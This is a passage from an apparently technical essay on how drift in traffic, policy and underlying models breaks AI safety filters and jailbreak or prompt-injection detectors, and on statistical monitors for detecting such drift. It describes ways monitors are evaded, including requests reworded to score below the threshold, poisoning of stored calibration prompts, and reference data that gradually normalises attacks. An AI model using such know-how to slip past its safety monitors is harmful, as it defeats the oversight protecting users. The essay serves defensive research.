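In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) doesn't. Suppose the news reports a serious software flaw, and the next day users send 10,000 extra questions about it, all harmless. The questions share vocabulary with real attacks, so 800 score 0.80 or above and 3,000 fall in the near-miss band. The provider blocks 1,800 exchanges instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 40% to 22%.

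Recall stays at 60% here because the harmful requests are the same as before. It could fall if, say, more of the traffic came in a language the classifier handles badly.

### More of the traffic is harmful

In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) doesn't. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier that flags 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in one week of January. An outbreak can make pneumonia more common without changing what it looks like on an X-ray. The equivalent for a filter would be three times as many people asking for help with the same attacks in the same words.

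A score depends only on the content, so if harmful and harmless content each look the same as before, the classifier blocks the same share of each. Recall stays at about 60% and the false-positive rate at 0.06%. But harmful exchanges rise from 670 to 2,010, so misses rise from 270 to 810.

The harmful share in each score range also changes. By Bayes' theorem, with π for prevalence,

odds of harm in a range = π / (1 − π) × p(range | harmful) / p(range | harmless)

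Label shift changes only the first factor. If π′ is the new prevalence, then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, harmful traffic triples and harmless traffic stays the same, so the odds of harm triple in every range. In the near-miss band, the odds go from 90:8,910 to 270:8,910, and the harmful share rises from 1% to 2.9%. Among blocked exchanges, the odds go from 400:600 to 1,200:600, so precision rises from 40% to 67%.

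A provider that tracked only precision would think its filter had improved on a day when 540 more harmful exchanges got through. A team reviewing the near-miss band would have a better chance of noticing, because a random sample of 900 exchanges from that band would contain about 26 harmful ones instead of 9.

The same formula shows why calibration doesn't last. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives an item a score of 0.50, the odds of harm are 1 to 1. After the odds triple, they are 3 to 1, so the item has a 75% chance of being harmful while its score is still 0.50. A threshold of 0.80 would now block only content with at least a 92% chance of harm. To keep blocking everything with at least an 80% chance, the provider would have to lower the threshold to 0.57. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this kind of correction, which requires the provider to know the new prevalence.

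### The definition of harm changes

In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same content becomes more or less harmful. A question about how a program stores passwords may be harmless until someone discovers a flaw in that program. The provider can also cause concept drift by rewriting its policy.

Suppose a new policy prohibits 300 of the day's exchanges that used to count as harmless, all with scores between 0.20 and 0.50. The scores don't change, so the filter blocks the same 1,000 exchanges. But 970 exchanges now count as harmful, so recall falls to 41%. The provider's old labels for these cases are also wrong, and it can't correct them by looking at scores.

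### Attackers change their wording

When attackers adapt, p(x | harmful) changes while p(x | harmless) stays the same. Suppose attackers learn to disguise 200 of the 400 blocked harmful requests so that they score below 0.20. Recall falls to 30%, but the near-miss band still contains the same 90 harmful exchanges, so reviewing it would not reveal the drop.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found misses of this kind in three public detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model processes, such as emails or web pages. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while changing the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a probability of 0.01 or less of being attacks, far below any plausible near-miss band.

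These were existing types of attack, not ones adapted in response to a block. Biswas also cites work in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over several months as attacks evolved.

### The same number of blocks from different causes

These are the results of each change to the worked example:

| Change | Blocked | Precision | Recall | Misses | Harmful share of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
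| None | 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 270 | 1% |
| 10,000 harmless questions about a flaw | 1,800 | 22% | 60% | 270 | 0.75% |
| Three times as much harmful traffic | 1,800 | 67% | 60% | 810 | 2.9% |
| Policy prohibits 300 more exchanges | 1,000 | 40% | 41% | 570 | 1% |
| Attackers disguise 200 requests | 800 | 25% | 30% | 470 | 1% |

The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of missed harm. It falls when attackers successfully disguise their requests, and it rises by the same 80% whether users are curious about a software flaw or the number of malicious users triples.

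Correcting the count doesn't help unless the provider knows why it rose. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the share of items a classifier flags, and for a filter that only blocks or allows, their method reduces to Rogan and Gladen's formula. When harmful traffic triples, the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.20%. But it also gives 0.20%, or about 2,000 harmful exchanges, on the day of the harmless questions, when there are only 670. The formula works only if the false-positive rate stays the same, and the harmless questions more than doubled it.

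*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the data alone. A provider can settle the question by having people label some of the blocked exchanges, since 22% and 67% are easy to tell apart. Real traffic may also change in both ways at once, for example if a new hacking tool attracts more attackers and changes what they ask. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found the assumption of pure covariate shift or pure label shift inadequate for common tasks.

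### Why a stable ranking can hide a broken threshold

Researchers often summarize a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking. If items in the same score range count as tied, the classifier in the worked example has an AUROC of about 0.92.

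Suppose an update raises every score without changing the order, so that items that scored 0.50 now score 0.80. The AUROC is still 0.92, but the filter blocks 10,000 exchanges instead of 1,000, as if someone had lowered the threshold to 0.50.

A strict threshold is especially sensitive to shifts in the scores because it depends on a small, extreme part of their distribution. Suppose the raw scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises these scores by half a standard deviation, the filter will flag 3.4% of harmless prompts, and a rise of one standard deviation will increase that to 9.2%. The AUROC won't change if the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount.

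Changes in the prompts can have a similar effect. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's internal attention patterns, then tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts unlike the classifier's training data. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. At the original threshold, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Choosing a new threshold using some labelled WildJailbreak prompts raised F1 to 0.664.

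Part of the problem was that the two sets had different proportions of harmful examples, which affects F1 but not AUROC. With both sets weighted to be half harmful, a threshold chosen on the original data gave an F1 on WildJailbreak within 0.006 of the best possible. Two other scoring methods still had larger gaps after the same adjustment.

### When the model underneath changes

A probe's scores depend on the activations of the language model it monitors, so replacing the model can change the scores even if the prompts and the probe stay the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two small open models. Fine-tuning a model lowered the AUROC of an unchanged probe by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered it that much in at most 3.3% of cases.

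*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines the threshold as well as the ranking. Shire and Kim trained a linear probe on each original model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated model. They ran 18 such tests, covering 16 public updates to models with up to nine billion parameters.

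In 10 of the 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled, which the paper calls failing closed. In one test it fell by more than half, which the paper calls failing open. The largest rise came when a chat-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. A similar rise in the worked example would increase the number of harmless exchanges blocked each day from 600 to about 9,000.

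Failing open is more dangerous, because users don't complain about harmful answers they wanted. Between two later chat versions of the same Mistral model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Under Duan's criteria, a probe fails if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70, so this probe would have passed in all 18 tests.

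Most of the change in a fixed threshold's false-positive rate is what we would expect if the harmless scores followed a bell curve. Shire and Kim predicted each new rate from the change in the mean and standard deviation of those scores. In the second phase of the study, their predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90.5% of 63 cases. Predictions that used only the change in the mean were that close in 73% of cases.

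The kind of training matters too. In a separate experiment on one Mistral model, fine-tuning on either of two safety datasets moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than fine-tuning on general instructions. Each result comes from a single training run. One of the safety datasets overlapped with the test data, but the other had no overlap and gave a similar result. An update that makes a model safer could therefore also make its probe's threshold unreliable.

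The evidence is less clear about which public updates carry the most risk. Eight of the nine tests in the first phase failed closed, mostly when a chat model replaced a base model. In the second phase, which covered later updates to chat models and individual training steps, two of nine failed closed and one failed open. But the phases also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference. The study doesn't show that any company leaves its probes unchanged when it replaces a model.

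### Repairs that need no new labels

Shire and Kim also tested ways to restore the 1% false-positive rate without having anyone label new prompts. The results below come from the nine tests in the first phase.

| Repair | False-positive rate as a multiple of the target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Reset the threshold using fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
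| Keep the threshold at the same rank in unlabelled traffic | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| The same, after the harmful share of traffic rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 on most tests |
| Rescale the probe's inputs using a half-harmful set | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Rescale the probe's inputs using live traffic | 4.7 to 24.4 |

Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts is the simplest and most reliable fix. The provider runs about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that the top 1% reach. The provider needs to have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold.

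Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that recall will return to its old level. For the update with the largest rise in false positives, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it, and 35.1% once the researchers had reset the threshold.

Resetting the threshold to its old rank in live traffic requires no stored prompts but fails under label shift. If the filter always blocks the top 1% of traffic and harmful traffic grows, harmful prompts fill up the top 1% and push the threshold higher, so more of them get through.

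Another repair, realignment, translates the new model's activations into the old model's format. Duan found that it fixed all 111 damaged probes it was tried on, but judged success by AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of realignment left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test, and another did so in six of nine.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts sits at about the tenth-highest score, so someone who slipped ten high-scoring harmful prompts into the set could push the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. When the researchers did this, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A provider could guard against this by also keeping a secret set of labelled harmful prompts and checking how many the filter still catches.

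### From curated prompts to real users

A threshold can be wrong from the start if the provider set it using unrepresentative prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals and a simpler one that looks for unusual text. They ran all five on four chat models, with thresholds set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on harmless prompts from real users.

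One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real prompts, depending on the chat model. A linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%. On WildChat, one of the two collections of real conversations, more than 5% of prompts were flagged in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK gave curated prompts lower scores than real ones, so a threshold set on curated prompts was too low for real traffic. A larger sample of curated prompts wouldn't fix that. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds on WildChat, which was a better starting point.

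Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to near 5%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. With Llama-2 as the chat model, MTK's average detection rate across 12 types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57%. One type adds a template and a string of odd characters to a harmful request. With Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on attacks of this type but caught 0.2% of them.

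For the same attack on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly nine in ten attacks had therefore scored in a narrow near-miss band just below the threshold, along with about 2% of harmless prompts. A reviewer reading that band would soon have noticed the attacks. Biswas found the opposite, and a provider can't know in advance where the next attack will score.

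Lowering the threshold to catch these attacks would have been fairly easy at a 5% false-positive rate, but most providers need a much lower rate. At 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

### Certified guardrails under shift

Some systems come with a statistical guarantee, which holds only if future traffic resembles the data used to establish it. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough and otherwise decline. The method is meant to certify that at least 90% of the answers are correct. Coverage is the share of traffic that the system answers under this certificate.

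Researchers tested the effect of shift using classifiers that sort requests by what the user wants. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the available categories. These requests weren't harmful, but increasing their share changes prevalence in the same way as an increase in harmful requests.

When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%. The researchers then adjusted the calibration data to match the new mix, using the ratio of new to old prevalence for each class. Precision rose to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated rather than exact ratios, it answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was only 86.7%, below the target.

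Reweighting can't correct for a change in meaning. The researchers simulated one by turning some confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Every request was as common as before, so the ratio of new to old frequency was 1 and reweighting had no effect. With 5% of these answers changed, freshly labelled examples restored precision to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. With 10% changed, even fresh labels were not enough to certify any threshold, and the system declined every request.

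A system that routes customer questions can pass the questions it declines to a person, but a safety filter that couldn't certify any of its traffic would have to block everything, send it all to a weaker model, or run without the guarantee.

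## Monitoring score distributions for change

Labelling enough exchanges to estimate recall can take weeks, but the classifier in the worked example already produces a million scores a day. A provider can compare each day's scores with those from a period when the filter worked as intended, and investigate if they differ. Any such monitor has to balance false alarms against the delay between a real change and the alarm.

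### The near-miss band on a control chart

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. For a safety classifier, the input could be the number of exchanges in the near-miss band each day. (The band's share of traffic is better if total traffic varies a lot, but in this example the total hardly changes.) The statistic is the day's distance from normal, in standard deviations:

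y = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the day's count, μ is the normal average and σ is the normal standard deviation. The provider raises an alarm when y is above 3 or below −3.

When harmful traffic triples, the band grows from 9,000 exchanges a day to 9,180. If exchanges arrive independently at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √9,000, or about 95, so the extra 180 exchanges are an increase of 1.9 standard deviations. But traffic also varies with weekends, holidays and product launches. If the standard deviation is 5% of the daily count, or 450 exchanges, the same increase is only 0.4 standard deviations.

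Because this chart treats each day separately, it can miss a small change for a long time. On average, it would take about 7 days to detect the tripling in the Poisson case and about 200 days with 5% variation. The 10,000 harmless questions about a software flaw would set off the alarm on the first day, because they add 3,000 exchanges to the band, which is almost 7 standard deviations even with 5% variation.

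For this change, the provider would do better to chart the number of blocks, which rises from 1,000 to 1,800. The band chart is more useful when new harmful requests score just below the threshold and the number of blocks doesn't change.

### CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are large enough to matter. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the version for increases:

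Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Each day the provider adds the new deviation yₜ to a running sum and subtracts a constant k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. If the sum falls below zero, it is reset to zero. An alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit h. A second sum tracks decreases. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which gives a false alarm every 465 days on average.

In the Poisson case, a typical day after the change adds 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4 to the sum. The sum goes from 1.4 to 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6, passing the alarm threshold of 5 on the fourth day. With 5% variation, a typical day adds 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the sum tends to fall back to zero and reaches 5 only after an unusual run of high days.

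A table of average delays from JMP, a maker of statistical software, brackets both cases. The CUSUM takes 5.75 days to detect a change of 1.5 standard deviations and 4.01 days for 2. For smaller changes, it takes 38 days at 0.5 standard deviations and 139 days at 0.25. An approximate formula fills in the values between:

| | Poisson variation only | 5% daily variation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 95 | 450 |
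| Size of the increase, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Average delay, control chart | 7 days | 200 days |
| Average delay, CUSUM | 4 days | 60 days |

During those 60 days, the filter would let through about 32,000 more harmful exchanges than usual.

A provider can tune the chart to the change it most wants to detect. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the method from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without the change. If the mean has risen by δ standard deviations, the logarithm of that ratio for one day is

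δ × (y − δ/2)

so adding up the evidence amounts to adding up y − δ/2. The best k is therefore half the size of the change. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, puts it, this choice gives the shortest delay of any CUSUM with the same average time between false alarms. For a change of 0.4 standard deviations, k should be 0.2. If the provider also raises h to about 9.8, to keep false alarms at one in 465 days, the average delay falls from 60 days to about 42.

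Explaining the 5% variation would help more. If much of it comes from quiet weekends, for instance, the provider can compare Sundays with Sundays and work with a smaller standard deviation. The provider has to account for such patterns anyway, because the published delays assume that days are independent and that the normal mean and standard deviation are known.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic on a sliding window

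A chart of one band ignores changes elsewhere in the distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares all the scores at once. For every score x, it takes the share of recent items that scored x or less, subtracts the same share for a reference set, and reports the largest gap:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The recent items come from a sliding window, such as the last 100 exchanges, and the provider raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. For two samples of 100, the standard limit at the 5% significance level is about 0.19, so a change that affects less than about a fifth of traffic will usually go unnoticed.

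Larger samples lower the limit, but not by enough for the worked example. Comparing two full days of a million scores each gives a limit of about 0.0019. When harmful traffic triples, harmful exchanges are still only 0.2% of the total, so D is about 0.001 and the test would miss the attack. The 10,000 harmless questions produce a D of at least 0.0037, so the test would raise an alarm about the news story.

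The standard limits also require separate samples. Successive windows of 100 scores share 99 of them, so a provider has to find the right limit by simulation.

### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

The text of the traffic can change even if the scores don't. To detect that, a provider can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a classifier computes to represent each text. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y:

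k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This is close to 1 for similar texts and close to 0 for very different ones. (The σ here sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.) The statistic is then

MMD² = average k within the old texts + average k within the new texts − 2 × average k between old and new

If old and new texts come from the same distribution, the three parts of the statistic cancel on average. If the new texts resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, the statistic is positive. The provider can set the limit by repeatedly splitting the old texts at random into two groups, calculating the statistic each time, and choosing a value that only 5% of the splits exceed.

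MMD can detect changes that don't alter any scores, but it responds as readily to the start of a school term as to a new attack. It also compares texts in pairs, and a million exchanges make about 500 billion pairs, so a provider would have to run it on samples.

### Why a daily test eventually raises a false alarm

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If a provider runs one on fresh data every day and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is

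1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 79% after a month and almost certain after a few months. A stricter level only postpones the problem. Limits of three standard deviations give a false alarm on 0.27% of days, but over a year the chance is still about 63%.

The usual correction is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) notes that a simple version of this makes the monitor too conservative because it ignores how strongly the tests depend on one another.

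CUSUM will also raise a false alarm eventually. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains that this is certain for any monitor with a finite average time between false alarms. The alarm may also come early, since even a CUSUM that averages 465 days between false alarms has roughly a 6% chance of one in its first month. Many providers could live with that, because investigating one false alarm every year or so takes little work. False alarms are more serious if they automatically change the filter.

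### Betting that something has changed

A betting test can run forever and still keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. The provider starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets, on each new observation, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and the capital stays the same on average. The provider raises an alarm if the capital ever reaches 20.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives it in a general form. For a nonnegative capital M that starts at 1 and does not grow on average,

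P(M ever reaches a) ≤ 1/a

To see why, suppose the provider stops betting the first time its capital reaches 20. If the chance of that were more than 1 in 20, the average capital would be more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The inequality covers every moment at once, so the provider can check as often as it likes.

Suppose reviewers label 30 random exchanges from the near-miss band each day. Normally 1% are harmful, and the provider bets that the share has risen to 2.9%, as it would if harmful traffic tripled. Each harmful exchange multiplies the capital by 2.94, the ratio of the two shares, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.98. These odds are fair because 0.01 × 2.94 + 0.99 × 0.98 is 1. If harmful traffic triples on the day the test begins, the capital reaches 20 after about 270 labels, or nine days.

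The test is much slower if the change comes later. Before the change, the provider tends to lose its bets, and after 100 quiet days its capital has typically shrunk to a few trillionths of the starting amount. It then has to win back the loss, so the alarm takes about 80 days instead of nine. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of a standard test can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period.

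To fix this, they start a new bet at every step and combine the bets. Each bet gets a share of the starting capital, and the shares add up to at most 1, so Ville's inequality still holds. A bet that starts near the change has no old losses to recover, although its share is small. In their simulation of a large change in the mean, restarting made detection about 350 times faster when the change came latest. In the example, starting one new bet a day would cut the delay from 80 days to about a month.

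CUSUM, a closely related method, tracks the logarithm of the capital and resets the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These resets help CUSUM detect changes quickly, but they also remove the lifetime guarantee.

### Conformal test martingales

The bet on labels has a known starting point, a harmful share of 1%. Scores have no such simple distribution, but their ranks do. If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank among all the scores so far. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) turns the rank into a conformal p-value:

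p = (number of scores below the newest + θ × number equal to it) / number of scores so far

The newest score counts as equal to itself, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the scores have. The tester bets that they aren't evenly spread, and the resulting capital is called a conformal test martingale.

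One bet multiplies the capital by 0.3 × p^(−0.7). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. This bet detects a run of unusually low scores. The tester can also detect high scores by using a two-sided p-value, which is small at both extremes.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the scores are equally likely to arrive in any order. Ordinary traffic breaks this assumption whenever weekday users differ from weekend ones, so a conformal test can raise an alarm that is technically correct but useless. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the further problem of a monitored model that keeps learning from the data and so changes the scores. A filter that a provider retrains every week would have a similar problem.

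### A test on four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested several of these methods on two small classifiers based on DeBERTa and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (eight billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (nine billion). Each test fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts, then 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish, or jailbreaks from public collections. A KS monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200.

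Leong ran 800 such tests, covering five kinds of change. The monitor raised an alarm in all of them, but 106 didn't count as detections, because the alarm came before the change or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream with no change. That leaves a detection rate of 86.8%. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

The results varied by classifier. The delays below are averages over both window sizes, in prompts:

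| Classifier | False-alarm rate | Delay, paraphrased requests | Delay, public jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 | 24 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 | 42 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 | 28 |

Leong concludes that providers should tune the monitor separately for each classifier.

The delay was only 40 prompts, but the test was easy because every prompt after the change came from the new source, and most were harmful. Leong points out that the study therefore measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A classifier that correctly gave all the new prompts a score of 0.99 would still set off the alarm.

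In a simulation with smaller changes, the KS monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time only once 20% of traffic had shifted. CUSUM reached that detection rate at 4%, though it took about 930 prompts. A similar chart, which averages past values and gives the most weight to recent ones, also reached it at 4%. In the worked example, harmful traffic is still only 0.2% of the total after it triples.

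Mixed traffic also caused false alarms. Leong set the KS limit on prompts from a single source, then ran the monitor on harmless traffic that also included ordinary chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. For DeBERTa, the only classifier in this test, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The evidence on CUSUM is contradictory, since its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run and barely changed in another.

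Betting tests did not clearly beat the simpler KS monitor. One betting test detected the change in all 120 streams it was tried on, with no false alarms in 40 harmless streams. But the KS monitor had a smaller reference set in the original comparison. When Leong gave both methods the same 500 reference scores, the KS monitor's average delay was shorter, at 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7. A conformal martingale with one setting for all four classifiers kept false alarms at or below 1%, but detected only 57% to 77% of changes on the two larger models. MMD on embeddings detected every change it was tested on as soon as its window filled, with false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%.

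### When reweighting does nothing

Leong also tested a way to correct decisions after an alarm without new labels. It starts from conformal prediction, in which the system gives each item a set of possible labels ("safe", "harmful" or both) instead of a single verdict. Labelled calibration examples determine how large the sets must be to contain the right label 90% of the time. The share of sets that contain the right label is called coverage, and it can fall when new traffic stops resembling the calibration examples.

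Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore coverage by giving each calibration example a weight:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Examples that are common in the new traffic get more weight, and those that have become rare get less. Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones, and limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10.

The weighting had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and with only a few hundred examples the regression could separate old from new perfectly. No calibration example was scored as resembling the new traffic, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1, which is equivalent to using no weights.

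The failure was also hard to notice. A common check on weighted data is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is low when a few examples carry most of the weight. Here it was 300 out of 300, which normally suggests that the weighting is sound.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights fixed the collapse in the cases Leong tried. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, both collapsed again. These gains may be worth less than they look, because a set containing both labels always includes the correct one without identifying it, and Leong did not measure how many sets contained both. In addition, the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed the mix of labels as well as the wording.

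### Monitoring estimated errors

A deployer can monitor how often the classifier seems to be wrong instead of monitoring raw scores. Sandoval and Topcu do this with a method they call regime-conditional verification, which tracks their probes' estimates of how likely each decision is to be correct under the deployer's own policy. They use one probe for allowed items and another for blocked ones, because the two kinds of decision go wrong in different ways.

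For each type of decision, the monitor counts the items whose estimate falls below 0.5 and those below 0.95, and runs a CUSUM on each count. Training the probes requires labelled examples, but monitoring doesn't. After an alarm, the deployer labels about 300 new items to refit the probes, and more if that isn't enough. In the experiments, the labels came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano.

To test detection, the researchers ran recorded traffic through Llama Guard 3 and gradually added items from a category of harm new to the probes, raising their share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the added items had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no change.

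A KS monitor on ordinary scores also detected all 100 campaigns, more slowly (at 13.4% of traffic) but with no false alarms. Monitoring estimated errors is therefore useful mainly because the same probes can correct the classifier's decisions, so refitting them can repair the filter without retraining the classifier.

In 79 of 100 episodes, refitting kept recall and false positives within five percentage points of their levels before the change. Refitting used a median of 600 labels, including 300 to check the result. But recall improved in only 44 of those 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, and the median gain was 1.4 points. In a separate run that used all the available labels, 13 episodes still failed.

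Repeated attacks exposed another weakness. After each successful repair, the researchers added the new kind of attack to the reference traffic that the monitor treated as normal. In two of five sequences, a later campaign then set off no alarm. By that point, attacks made up 43% of the reference traffic in one sequence and 54% in the other. A provider that updates its reference after every alarm could gradually cause its monitor to treat attacks as normal.

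### What unlabelled scores cannot reveal

Suppose attackers start sending 200 harmful requests a day, worded so that each scores below 0.20. If ordinary users instead sent 200 extra harmless requests a day with exactly the same scores, the score log would be identical. The provider therefore can't distinguish the two cases using any statistic calculated from the log, however much data it collects.

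The provider would probably not notice anything. The lowest range would grow from 900,000 exchanges to 900,200, an increase of about a fifth of a Poisson standard deviation. If the attackers were people whose requests the filter used to block, the number of blocks would fall, and a CUSUM might detect that, but new attackers would not cause a fall.

A classifier's internal states contain more information than its scores. On one dataset, Sandoval and Topcu's probe caught 70% of the harmful items that Llama Guard had missed. A version that used only the score caught 22%, because Llama Guard tended to score the missed items as safe with high confidence. But the probe learned from labelled examples of past misses, and harmful items disguised in a new way may not resemble them.

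Methods meant to detect lost accuracy without labels face the same difficulty. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) looks for changes in a model's error instead of its inputs. Error is the right target, but without labels the method can only estimate it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that the guarantees of such methods rest on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check. Those assumptions fail when attackers find a new way to disguise harmful content.

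### A small, steady stream of random labels

A few random labels a day can give a provider information that a million scores cannot. Suppose reviewers again label 30 random exchanges from the near-miss band every day, which takes about an hour. The provider runs a CUSUM on the results, adding 1.08 for each harmful exchange and subtracting 0.02 for each harmless one. (These are the logarithms of the betting factors 2.94 and 0.98.) With about one false alarm every 465 days, this CUSUM would detect a tripling of harmful traffic in about 10 days, whereas the tuned CUSUM on the band's size took 42 days with 5% variation.

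The labels work better because the harmful share of a random sample hardly depends on how busy the day is. They also avoid the false alarm over the software flaw, because those harmless questions lower the harmful share of the band and the sum stays near zero. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* uses labels to separate harmful changes from harmless ones while still controlling false alarms.

To detect the 200 disguised requests, reviewers have to read exchanges from the lowest score range, where those requests raise the number of harmful exchanges from 90 to 290 in about 900,000. If reviewers labeled 900 of these exchanges a day, which would take 30 hours of work, the same kind of CUSUM would detect the increase in about three weeks. If they labeled only 30 a day, they would find a harmful exchange about once every 100 days, even after the attack began.

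A model's labels can speed up detection a little. Zhang, Cai and their co-authors extended prediction-powered inference to continuous monitoring, using one true label and 15 model labels at each step. Their monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error so far exceeds the normal error by more than a set tolerance. In one test, they began giving a language model questions it couldn't answer, and its average error crossed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor using only the true labels. In a test on images, a monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and errors were far more common than misses are in a safety filter, so the gain in the worked example would probably be smaller.

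A provider can also combine the two kinds of monitoring by labelling a fixed random sample every day and adding more labels whenever the scores change. The fixed sample has to continue even when the scores look normal, because a well-disguised attack would leave them looking that way. Reviewers also have to recognize the attack. If an attacker uses "food flavorings" as a code phrase and the reviewer takes it literally, the label will be wrong and the sum will not rise.

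## Resetting the threshold and retraining the classifier

Once a provider knows that its error rates have changed, it can respond in several ways. Moving the threshold takes minutes, while retraining the classifier takes new labels and usually a day or more of work. Each response repairs a different kind of drift:

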